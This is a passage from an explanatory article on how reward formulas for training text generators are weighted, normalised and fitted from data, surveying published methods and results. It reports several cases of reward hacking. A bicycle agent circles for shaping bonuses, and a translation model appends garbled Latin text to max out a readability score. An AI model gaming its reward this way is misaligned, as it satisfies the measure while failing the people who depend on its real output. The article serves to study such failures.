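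Some changes to a reward do not affect which policy is best. Adding 5 to the reward of every text raises every policy's average reward by 5, so the policies stay in the same order. The 5 has to be added once per text, because adding it for each token would favour longer texts. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also preserves the order, since it scales every policy's average equally. But multiplying only one part of the reward changes the exchange rate between that part and the others, which can change which policy is best.

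Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified another harmless change, called potential-based shaping. It gives a learner extra rewards along the way without changing the goal. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. When the learner moves from s to s′, it gets an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards. For a text generator, the state is the input together with the text so far, and γ is usually 1. The extra rewards for a whole text then add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because everything in between cancels. If the potential of every finished text is zero, the total depends only on the input, and no text gains an advantage over another.

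For example, the potential could be the number of different facts stated so far. The generator earns a point each time it states a new fact, but loses all these points when it ends the text. The points provide earlier feedback without changing the goal. If the designer forgets the deduction at the end, the points become a permanent reward for completeness, which changes the relative weight of omissions and repetitions.

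Bonuses for apparent progress can do more damage. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a learner that loses a point at every step and gets 100 points for reaching its goal. If it also gets three points for each move in the right direction, it scores more by going in circles than by reaching the goal. Deducting three points for each move back removes that incentive. Klassen cites a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

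Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged in every task. Wiewiora (2011) later showed that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. It can therefore change how quickly a program learns without changing the best policy.

Squaring the scores can change the order of policies, even when all the scores are positive or zero and the texts therefore stay in the same order. A policy that always earns 2 has a higher average than one that earns 0 half the time and 3 half the time, which averages 1.5. After squaring, the averages are 4 and 4.5, so the second policy is ahead. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes preserve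 every comparison between such gambles. Apart from changes to rewards that the learner can never receive, the only ones are positive rescaling and potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting point.

With a KL penalty, rescaling the reward now changes the best policy. Multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β, the strength of the penalty, by 10. In the earlier Cotto example with β = 1, the best policy writes the complete description 30% of the time. Doubling all the rewards raises this to 43%, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 98%. Adding a constant to all the rewards still leaves the best policy unchanged. Skalse and colleagues similarly proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change policies that earn a bonus for keeping their choices random, but rescaling does.

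With a KL penalty, penalties of 6 and 2 therefore produce a different policy from penalties of 3 and 1, although one omission counts as much as three repetitions in both cases. The KL penalty also makes it possible to target an omission rate of 10%, because the divergence is not an average of fixed scores for individual texts. If 20% of a base model's texts contain an omission and β = 1, a penalty of about 0.81 for each such text makes 10% the only optimal rate.

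## Reward formulas in use, and how far results depend on them

Developers chose round numbers for some of the constants in published reward formulas, found others by trial and error, and based a few on measurements.

### Formulas for dialogue, summaries and molecules

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, trained a chatbot with a reward that had three parts. Ease of answering was high when the other speaker was unlikely to respond with a dull stock phrase. Information flow was high when a speaker's consecutive turns differed in meaning. Semantic coherence was high when the reply was probable given the conversation, and the previous turn was probable given the reply. Without this last part, an ungrammatical or incoherent reply could have earned a high reward. As *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (2021) explains, the total was a weighted sum:

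reward = 0.25 × ease of answering + 0.25 × information flow + 0.5 × semantic coherence

Li and colleagues stated these weights without deriving them. Coherence has half the total weight, but the parts have different scales, so the weights alone don't show how much each part affects the reward the chatbot learned from. Information flow is the negative logarithm of a similarity score, so lowering the similarity of two turns from 0.9 to 0.5 adds about 0.15 to the total reward. Making every word of a reply twice as probable adds about 0.35 through coherence.

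Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summariser on a mixture of two losses:

loss = γ × reward loss + (1 − γ) × likelihood loss

The reward was the ROUGE score, and γ was 0.9984, which gave the reward loss 624 times the weight of the likelihood loss. Paulus and colleagues described γ as a correction for the different magnitudes of the two losses, so this ratio doesn't measure their relative importance. They kept some likelihood training because a model can raise its ROUGE score without writing more readable or relevant summaries.

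The summariser trained on ROUGE alone scored highest on one version of ROUGE, with 41.2 compared with 39.9 for the mixture, which gave likelihood a weight of only 0.0016. But people rated the ROUGE-only summaries lowest and the mixture's highest. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) gives average readability ratings of 4.18 for ROUGE alone, 6.76 for likelihood alone and 7.04 for the mixture, and relevance ratings of 6.32, 7.14 and 7.45 in the same order.

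Chemists use similar formulas for programs that write molecules as strings of characters. One common benchmark is penalised logP:

score = logP − synthesis difficulty − ring penalty

Here logP is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a molecule's concentration in a fatty liquid to its concentration in water. The ring penalty is the number of atoms beyond six in the molecule's largest ring. Kusner, Paige and Hernández-Lobato (2017), in *Grammar Variational Autoencoder*, used this score but standardised each term by subtracting its average over a large collection of known molecules and dividing by its standard deviation.

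Standardising the terms sets their weights indirectly. In a widely used version of the score, the standard deviation is about 1.43 for logP and 0.29 for the ring penalty, because few molecules in the collection have large rings. One extra ring atom therefore lowers the score as much as a five-unit drop in logP, which is a 100,000-fold change in the underlying ratio. This weighting doesn't reflect how much trouble large rings cause a chemist. The formula also has no upper limit. Adding carbon atoms to a chain keeps raising logP, so later programs could reach very high scores with long chains that would make poor drugs.

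Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, used a threshold to choose between two scores instead of adding them. They trained one model to score answers for helpfulness and another to score them for safety, both from 0 to 1. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially dangerous or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe answers. These figures measure the threshold's effect, but a developer must still judge whether missing 45% of unsafe answers is acceptable. A higher threshold would have caught more unsafe answers but also flagged more safe ones. The reward can also change abruptly at the threshold. For an ordinary prompt, a very helpful answer might earn 0.14 if its safety score is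 0.14, and 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16.

### Formulas for current language models

OpenAI trained models to answer the safe part of a risky request instead of refusing outright. The reward, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), was the product of two scores from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. For example, a perfectly helpful but completely unsafe answer would get 0, while a curt refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety would get 0.08. Averaging the scores would reverse the order, giving the unsafe answer 0.5 and the refusal 0.45.

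The product has no visible weights, but it is still one choice among many. Squaring the safety score before multiplying would be equally simple and would penalize small safety lapses more heavily.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a list of criteria for each question and label each criterion by importance. In one version of their method, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, while avoiding a pitfall has a weight of 0.9. The reward is the summed weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the summed weight of all the criteria.

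With these weights, an answer that misses an essential criterion can outscore one that meets it. If a list has one essential and two important criteria, an answer that meets only the essential one scores 0.42, while an answer that meets only the two important ones scores 0.58. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing a judging model the whole list and having it give one overall score. This version did better in their tests, but the weights are then implicit in the model's judgment and nobody can read them.

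Another current formula trains models to call external tools, such as a weather service. Liu and colleagues took it from an earlier project, ToolRL, and used it to test GDPO, their method for training with several rewards. A model earns 1 for output in the required format, plus a correctness reward:

correctness = 6 × (points earned / points available) − 3

An output earns one point for choosing the right tools, one per call for the right parameter names, and one for each correct parameter value. The 3 does not affect which output is best, but the 6 makes the range of the correctness reward six times as wide as that of the format reward.

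The weight of each error also depends on the task. A single call with two parameters has four points available, so choosing the right tool is worth 1.5 units of reward, more than correct formatting. A call with eight parameters has ten points, so choosing the right tool is worth only 0.6, even though choosing the wrong one could be equally serious in both cases.

### Five formulas for the same aims

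de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, compared several ways of combining the same two measurements. They trained a Llama 2 model to continue short prompts in a negative and informal style. One classifier estimated whether a text was negative, and another whether it was informal. They then counted how many of the trained model's texts had both styles, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text more predictable.

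| Reward formula | Texts with both styles | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the classifiers' probabilities | 38.5% | 76.6 |
| Sum of recalibrated probabilities | 19.0% | 73.5 |
| Sum of the raw scores behind the probabilities | 52.7% | 98.9 |
| +1 for each style present, −1 for each style absent | 56.8% | 32.3 |
| Weights that change with the classifiers' gradients | 60.3% | 31.5 |

Before this training, about 34% of the model's texts were both negative and informal. Depending on the formula, the effect of training ranged from cutting that share almost in half to nearly doubling it. All five formulas are reasonable ways to ask for negative, informal text.

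Different reward formulas can rank the same texts differently. Suppose one text has a 95% probability of being negative and a 20% probability of being informal, while another scores 55% on both. Adding the probabilities gives 1.15 for the first text and 1.10 for the second. Scoring each style as 1 if present and −1 if absent gives 0 for the first and 2 for the second. De Langis and colleagues suspected that a simple sum lets a model raise one score and get stuck before it learns to combine the styles.

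One weakness of the comparison is that the same classifiers supplied the reward and judged the results. A reward that checks whether each style is present closely matches a test that counts texts with both styles. Human raters did prefer the changing weights to the raw scores, for both style and naturalness, but they did not rate the other three formulas. The best formula also depended on the aim. When de Langis and colleagues asked for negative and formal text, the present-or-absent formula was about 10 percentage points better on formality, and the changing weights were about 8 points better on negativity.

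### Adding before normalising

Training can also discard information that the reward formula captures. GRPO compares outputs that the model wrote for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each output.

Developers who use several rewards usually add them and then normalise the total. Liu and colleagues showed that an output that earns two rewards can then get no more credit than an output that earns one. In their example, two outputs can each earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.4142, so the advantages are the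 same.

GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

| Totals of the two outputs | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

Both methods rank the two outputs correctly, but GRPO loses the size of the gap, so it treats a prompt where one output is much better the same as one where it is slightly better. GDPO restores some of this information but not all. Liu and colleagues give the example of three outputs that each total 1, two by earning one reward and the third by earning the other. The two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still add up to zero for every output.

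In tests of tool use, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy when trained with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its output had the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also makes the two cases in the table distinct, but a model trained that way never produced the correct format in the test.

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect when they trained models to describe images. Their three rewards measured whether the statements in a caption were correct, how much of a reference caption it covered, and how well it was written. On DCScore, a test of correctness and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training. With equal weights in both runs, training raised the score to 52.0 when they normalised each reward before adding them, and lowered it to 38.0 when they added the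 rewards before normalising.

GDPO's advantage held for only one of two models when *SAW* repeated the tool-use comparison on a newer version of the test. GDPO led 33.8% to 32.6% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model but trailed 35.6% to 36.3% with the 3-billion-parameter model.

Separate normalisation also changes what the weights mean. Ichihara and Jinnai (2025), in *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, proved a simple result about GRPO with equal weights. If the rewards vary independently and the group is large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

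σᵢ / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … )

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward. With standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1, the correlations are 0.95 and 0.32. The reward that varies more dominates training even though the weights are equal. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, met the same problem with image generators and found the weights of a plain sum extremely hard to tune.

GDPO removes this effect by dividing each reward by its own standard deviation. The 6 in the tool-use formula, which matters under GRPO, then cancels out. However, this division also makes the penalty larger for rarer errors. In a group of 16 outputs, where each output earns a reward of 1 if it omits no facts, omitting a fact lowers the normalised score by 1.9 if half of the outputs do so and by 4.0 if only one does.

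### When changing the weights changes little

Liu and colleagues also tested whether developers can use weights to set priorities. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a further reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.25, which should have made the model more likely to write long answers when a problem required them.

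On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model exceeded the length limit 85.6% of the time before training. After training, the rate was 2.1% with a length weight of 1 and 2.3% with a weight of 0.5. Only a weight of 0.25 made a visible difference, raising the rate to 4.9%. With GDPO, lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 made long answers rarer, the opposite of the intended effect.

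Liu and colleagues argued that this happened because writing less is easier than solving harder problems. The model therefore learned to be brief within about 100 steps, and its accuracy fell at first.

The arithmetic of GRPO is another reason. Suppose every answer in a group is wrong, but some are short enough to earn the length reward. With a length weight of w, the short answers score w and the long ones score 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is also proportional to w, so the weight cancels. The push towards short answers is equally strong whether w is 1 or 0.25. The weight matters only in groups where correctness also varies, and these are less common when problems are hard.

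The remedy was to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one. An answer now earned the length reward only if it was also correct:

| Answer | Separate rewards | Conditional reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 + w | 1 + w |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | w | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

The model no longer learns anything about length from a group whose answers are all wrong. The next table gives accuracy on AIME and then the share of answers over the limit, both in per cent. Before training, they were 55.4 and 85.6.

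| Length weight | GRPO, separate | GDPO, separate | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

With the conditional reward, lowering the weight steadily increased the share of long answers, as expected. With separate rewards, no weight brought accuracy back to its level before training. Accuracy under GRPO did rise by about three points as the length weight fell. AIME has few problems, so small differences between neighbouring rows are weak evidence.

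Changing the structure of the formula therefore had more effect than changing its constants. The new structure can also be justified, because a short wrong answer is of little use to someone who wants a solution. But this reason does not explain why the limit should be 4,000 tokens rather than 3,000 or 6,000.

### Weights that adjust themselves

If fixed weights are hard to choose and sometimes have little effect, a program could adjust them during training. Ichihara and Jinnai did this with AW-GRPO, which lowers the weight of any reward that is rising quickly. At each step it estimates the slope of each reward over recent steps and updates the weights as follows:

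new weight = old weight × exp(−η × slope)

It then keeps the weights within fixed limits and rescales them so they add up to 1. The idea is that a rapid rise often means the model has found a shortcut.

One of their tasks was to translate English into easy Japanese. They used BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to a reference translation, and jReadability, a score for how easy Japanese text is to read. The readability score can rise when a text contains non-Japanese characters, and the model trained with equal weights on the two scores exploited this. After one translation, it added a garbled line in Latin letters and received a perfect readability score.

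| Model | BLEURT | jReadability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| GRPO with equal weights | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| AW-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.80 |

AW-GRPO gave BLEURT an average weight of 0.69 and readability 0.31. A language model acting as judge preferred its translations in 74.5% of comparisons.

The automatic weights avoided a bad result here, but they also set a trade-off between faithfulness and readability that nobody had chosen. Training on BLEURT alone raised it to 0.70, so the model could have become a more faithful translator. AW-GRPO left BLEURT where it started and improved readability instead. That may be right for emergency instructions but wrong for a contract. The update rule treats both cases the same way because it uses only how fast each score is changing. A reward can also rise quickly because the model is learning something easy and useful.

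The developer still has to set η, the limits on the weights and the number of recent steps used to estimate the slope. These settings are harder to connect to a purpose than a weight is. A developer can choose a weight by deciding how much accuracy to give up for readability, but η doesn't correspond to any preference a reader of a translation would have.

Results were mixed on a second task, in which Ichihara and Jinnai trained models to write advertisements. The models were rewarded for resembling the work of professional copywriters and for variety, with a penalty of 1 for breaking a rule such as the length limit. AW-GRPO broke the length limit in 34 of 2,500 advertisements, compared with 50 for GRPO. A program that predicts which advertisement people will click rated GRPO's higher in 74.8% of comparisons. When the researchers required every advertisement to include certain keywords, the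 program rated AW-GRPO's higher in 72.2%. Which method scored better therefore depended on a keyword rule that has no obvious connection with how to weight the rewards.

*SAW* instead weights each reward in proportion to the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean in the current batch. A reward that nearly every output already earns has a low ratio, so it gets little weight. In the tool-use task, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps while the format reward was still low, so the method shifted weight to format.

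GDPO has a flaw when a reward is almost at its maximum. The remaining differences between outputs may be noise, and GDPO enlarges them by dividing by the standard deviation. In one example in *SAW*, random variations of 0.05 become advantages of up to 1.41, large enough to reverse the order of two outputs.

The method's gains were modest. On a summarisation task scored out of 20, it raised GRPO's score from 18.20 to 18.80 and GDPO's from 18.80 to 19.07. It added less than 3% to the time for each step in the tool-use task, whereas a competing gradient-based method added about 160% to 190%.

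*SAW* leaves more room for deliberate choice than AW-GRPO because developers can multiply the automatic weights by their own priorities. But the automatic weights can still outweigh those priorities. Suppose half of the outputs earn the format reward, so its ratio of standard deviation to mean is 1, while correctness has a mean of 5 out of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, so its ratio is 0.2. The automatic weights are then 0.83 for format and 0.17 for correctness. If a developer makes correctness twice as important, its weight rises to 0.33, which is still less than the weight for format.

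Advocates of the method could reply that this is temporary and only directs effort to where the model can still learn. That is a good answer if the rewards don't conflict, but if they do, the weights affect the final model as well as the speed of training. And if the weights change at every step, no single formula describes what training maximised, so the priorities are hard to inspect or dispute.

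Ye and colleagues set the reward weights in BalCapRL by hand, although the method normalises each reward. For their main results they used 0.1 for correctness, 0.3 for coverage and 0.3 for writing quality, citing better empirical results. They counted the reward for writing quality only if a caption was between half and twice as long as the reference.

### The case for equal weights

Psychologists have an old argument that the weights in a formula hardly matter. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) examined formulas that predict an outcome from several measurements, such as a graduate student's success from test scores and earlier grades. He compared the usual method, which fits the weights to past cases, with standardising the measurements and adding them up with equal weights.

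| Prediction | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students' grades | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The figures are correlations between the prediction and the outcome. Equal weights did slightly better than fitted weights for grades, clearly better for professors' ratings and worse for diagnosis. Fitted weights can do worse because they also fit chance patterns in the past cases. Dawes concluded that the important work is choosing the right measurements and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

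If Dawes's argument also holds for rewards, almost any sensible weights would give nearly the same ranking, so inventing the formula would do little harm. That would considerably weaken the complaint by Hoang and colleagues. GDPO with equal weights resembles Dawes's method, since it standardises each reward and adds the results.

The mathematics shows when this works. Take two standardised features with correlation ρ, and compare their plain sum with a sum that gives one of them w times the weight of the other. The correlation between the two sums is

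(w + 1) √((1 + ρ)/2) / √(w² + 2ρw + 1)

For w = 3, this gives:

| Correlation between the features | Correlation between the two sums |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.9 | 0.42 |

Tripling the weight on test scores or grades hardly changes who ranks highest when good scores go with good grades. But if one feature tends to get worse as the other gets better, the original and reweighted formulas can disagree about most cases.

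### How training changes the correlations

Training a text generator on a reward formula changes how the formula's features correlate, because the generator produces the texts that the formula scores. This differs from predicting a student's success from test scores and grades, which leaves the correlation between them unchanged.

Training can cause this by removing easy improvements. An untrained generator may write some careless texts that both omit and repeat facts, and some good texts that do neither. The two errors then occur together, and any sensible weights favour the good texts. Once the careless texts are gone, the remaining ones may differ mainly in having more of one error and less of the other. In the three restaurant descriptions discussed earlier, omissions and repetitions have a correlation of −0.98, which is why a small change in the weight of an omission changed which description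 scored highest.

Training can also make a feature a worse measure of the quality it is supposed to track. The readability score that Ichihara and Jinnai used was designed for Japanese text written by people. Foreign characters caused no problem until training rewarded a model for adding them. Similarly, equal weights could have worked well for ranking human translations and still have been a poor reward for training the model.

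Dawes's result should therefore apply less well the harder the developer optimises. Using a formula to pick the best of five finished drafts is close to the situation Dawes studied, while training a model for thousands of steps is much further from it.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. For each setting, they wrote down a "true" reward and trained agents of different sizes on flawed versions of it. Four of the nine flawed rewards had the right features but the wrong weights. The other five had different flaws, such as leaving out a feature, replacing one with something similar or measuring it in only part of the setting.

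Of the four rewards with wrong weights, only one led larger agents to do worse on the true reward than smaller ones. That reward gave too small a penalty for changing lanes in traffic. The other three gave too little weight to acceleration in traffic, health in the pandemic or smooth movement in the game. Of the five rewards with other flaws, four led larger agents to do worse.

This supports part of Dawes's view even under optimisation, since having the right features mattered more often than having the right weights. But wrong weights were sometimes harmful. Nine examples are too few to estimate how often either problem occurs, and none involved text.

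Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in image captioning, which is closer to text generation. They varied the weight on correctness and kept the other two weights at 0.3. CaptionQA tests how well a caption helps a reader answer questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions with those of other models.

| Weight on correctness | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
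| DCScore | 41.2 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| CaptionQA | 73.6 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| CapArena | −13.8 | −3.8 | −5.8 | −12.0 | −10.0 |

Including correctness in the reward raised DCScore by almost ten points, but quadrupling its weight from 0.1 to 0.4 changed DCScore and CaptionQA by less than two points. CapArena scores were more sensitive to the weight and were best at 0.1, which Ye and colleagues adopted. DCScore was best at 0.2 and CaptionQA at 0.4. The trials narrowed the range of sensible weights, but the final choice still depended on which test Ye and colleagues valued most.

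Trials of this kind can also miss failures that appear only in larger agents, if the weights are tested only on small ones. In the traffic example, the small penalty for changing lanes did little damage in small agents, but the true reward dropped abruptly once the agents were large enough to exploit it.

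## How data can fix the weights

A developer can set the weights from data instead of guessing them or comparing trial runs. They choose the features and measure each feature's average in a collection of human texts. Many distributions have those averages, so they take the one closest to a base model. That distribution's formula contains a weighted sum of the features, and the averages determine the weights.

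Suppose that a base model omits a fact in 40% of its restaurant descriptions and repeats one in 20%. The two faults are independent, so a description that omits a fact is as likely as any other to repeat one. Each fault occurs in 10% of the human descriptions. Let φ₁(y) be 1 if description y omits a fact and 0 otherwise, and let φ₂(y) be 1 if y repeats a fact and 0 otherwise. Both features should then average 0.1.

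Many distributions meet these two targets. The table shows the base model and two distributions that do:

| Kind of description | Base model | Faults independent | Faults always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 48% | 81% | 90% |
| Omission only | 32% | 9% | 0% |
| Repetition only | 12% | 9% | 0% |
| Both faults | 8% | 1% | 10% |
| KL divergence from the base model | 0 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The figures in the last row assume that descriptions of the same kind keep their relative probabilities from the base model, which the two targets don't require. A generator could meet both targets by memorising four descriptions, one of each kind, and writing them in the proportions 81, 9, 9 and 1, but it would be useless. Choosing the distribution closest to the base model rules this out, because a distribution over four texts is very far from that of a model that could write thousands.

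### The closest distribution

In general, let a be the base model, φ₁ to φₖ the features, and μ₁ to μₖ their averages in the data. The task is to find the distribution p that minimises KL(p ‖ a), subject to the probabilities p(y) summing to one and the average of each φᵢ under p equalling μᵢ.

The usual tool for such problems is the method of Lagrange multipliers. It multiplies each condition by an unknown number, its multiplier, and subtracts the results from the KL divergence:

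sum of p(y) log (p(y) / a(y)) − sum over i of λᵢ (sum of p(y) φᵢ(y) − μᵢ) − ν (sum of p(y) − 1)

At the solution, the derivative of this expression with respect to each probability p(y) is zero:

log (p(y) / a(y)) + 1 − λ₁φ₁(y) − … − λₖφₖ(y) − ν = 0

Solving for p(y) gives a(y) times the exponential of the weighted features, times a factor that is the same for every text. That factor only makes the probabilities add up to one, so we can write it as 1/Z:

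p(y) = a(y) e^{λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y)} / Z

The weights are the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints on the averages. The weighted sum of features follows from minimising the KL divergence, so the developer did not have to choose that form. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) follows the same steps for images with a uniform base distribution, and *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) covers any base distribution.

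The derivative shows what form a solution must have, but not that it is the closest distribution or the only one. A short argument settles both points. Take any other distribution q with the right averages. According to the formula, log (p(y) / a(y)) equals the weighted sum of the features minus log Z. The average of this quantity depends only on the averages of the features, which p and q share, so it is the same under both. Under p, it is KL(p ‖ a). Splitting log (q/a) into log (q/p) + log (p/a) and averaging under q therefore gives

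KL(q ‖ a) = KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ a)

KL(q ‖ p) is positive unless q and p are the same, so any q other than p is further from the base model than p is. In the table, p is the column with independent faults. The other column's divergence from the base model (0.59) is the sum of its divergence from p (0.33) and p's divergence from the base model (0.26).

This method of choosing a distribution came from physics. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed that when only some averages of a system are known, we should assume the distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. He called this choice "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Holmes explains in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Jaynes had found the entropy formula in Claude Shannon's work on communication and saw that the same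 reasoning applied far beyond physics. Khalifa and colleagues note that Jaynes's principle is the special case of this method in which the base model gives every output the same probability.

Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, studied the problem for any base and without Lagrange multipliers. He treated the KL divergence like a squared distance. Finding p then resembles dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane, and the equation above corresponds to Pythagoras' theorem. He credited Solomon Kullback with an earlier version of the result. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derived the formula's main properties by rearranging one equation about differences between KL divergences.

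### Solving the example

For a feature that is either 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the probability of every text with the feature by e^λ and then rescales. This multiplies the feature's odds by e^λ. When the features are independent in the base model, each weight can be calculated separately.

The base model's odds of an omission are 40 to 60, or 2/3, and the odds in the data are 10 to 90, or 1/9. Multiplying 2/3 by 1/6 gives 1/9, so the weight is −ln 6, or about −1.79. For repetitions, the odds have to fall from 1/4 to 1/9, a factor of 1/2.25, so the weight is −ln 2.25, or about −0.81.

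We can check this by dividing the base model's share of descriptions with only an omission by 6, the share with only a repetition by 2.25, and the share with both by 13.5. The original shares of 48%, 32%, 12% and 8% become 48, 5.33, 5.33 and 0.59, which add up to 59.26. Dividing each by this total gives 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, as in the table.

### Maximum likelihood gives the same weights

Another way to fit the weights is to choose those that make the human texts most probable. This is maximum likelihood, the principle behind the cross-entropy training that produced the base model. Here the base model stays fixed and only the weights change. The average log-probability of the human texts is

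(average of log a(y) over the data) + λ₁μ₁ + … + λₖμₖ − log Z

When λᵢ changes, the first term stays the same and the weighted sum changes at the rate μᵢ. Since Z is the sum of a(y) e^{λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y)} over all texts, the derivative of log Z is

(1/Z) × sum over y of a(y) φᵢ(y) e^{λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y)} = sum over y of p(y) φᵢ(y)

which is the average of φᵢ under the model. The gradient for each weight is therefore

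average of φᵢ in the data − average of φᵢ under the model

In the example, both weights start at zero, so the model's averages are 0.4 and 0.2 and the gradients are −0.3 and −0.1. Adding these gradients to the weights lowers the omission rate to 33.1% and the repetition rate to 18.4%. Further steps lower both rates until they reach 10%, where the gradients are zero. The closest distribution had to meet this same condition. Parshakova and colleagues also point out that the log-likelihood has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck.

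Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty (1995) proved in *Inducing Features of Random Fields* that the two approaches always select the same distribution. One approach takes all the distributions with the right averages and selects the one closest to the base model. The other takes all the distributions of the exponential form and selects the one that best predicts the data.

They used the method to model English spelling from a base in which all characters were equally likely. The most useful feature was whether a character is a lower-case letter. Its weight of 1.944 makes a string about seven times as probable with a lower-case letter in a given position as with any other character there. Strings sampled from this model included "xevo" and "ijjiir". After the program had added 1,000 features, the samples included "was", "there" and "homes", and near-words such as "reaser". With a uniform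 base, the features have to supply all the structure of the text. A language model used as the base already writes fluent text, so a few features can be enough to correct it.

### Computing the weights

*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* points out that for most features, no formula gives the weights directly. One exception is the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which can result from constraining the averages of a quantity and its square. In other cases a program has to search for the weights, which requires the model's averages at each setting it tries.

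Khalifa and colleagues sampled a batch of texts from the base model and gave each text an importance of e^{λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y)}. The importance-weighted average of a feature over the batch estimates its average under p. The program can adjust the weights λᵢ until these estimates reach the targets, using the same batch throughout. It does not need to generate text from p, which is harder and requires further training.

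Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, likewise estimate the weights from a batch of base-model samples. Their main examples include models of protein structure, which can produce certain shapes more or less often than they occur in nature. They call the fitted weighted sum a reward and train the model on it with a KL penalty.

In simulations by Smith and colleagues, this method could not find weights for more than about 30 constraints at once. Reweighting a batch can only produce averages that some mixture of the sampled texts has. If 1% of human texts contain a joke and none of the sampled texts do, no weight on jokes will raise the estimated rate above zero. With many features, reweighting the batch is more likely to miss some targets, even if the base model could meet them all. Smith and colleagues therefore developed a second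 method that penalises the gap between the model's averages and the targets. It does not need the weights, and it handled up to 1,000 constraints.

### Changing the units

Feature matching avoids the problem of units that affected hand-chosen weights. Suppose that a developer multiplies a feature φᵢ by some number c other than zero. Its average in the data becomes cμᵢ, so the new constraint is

sum over y of p(y) cφᵢ(y) = cμᵢ

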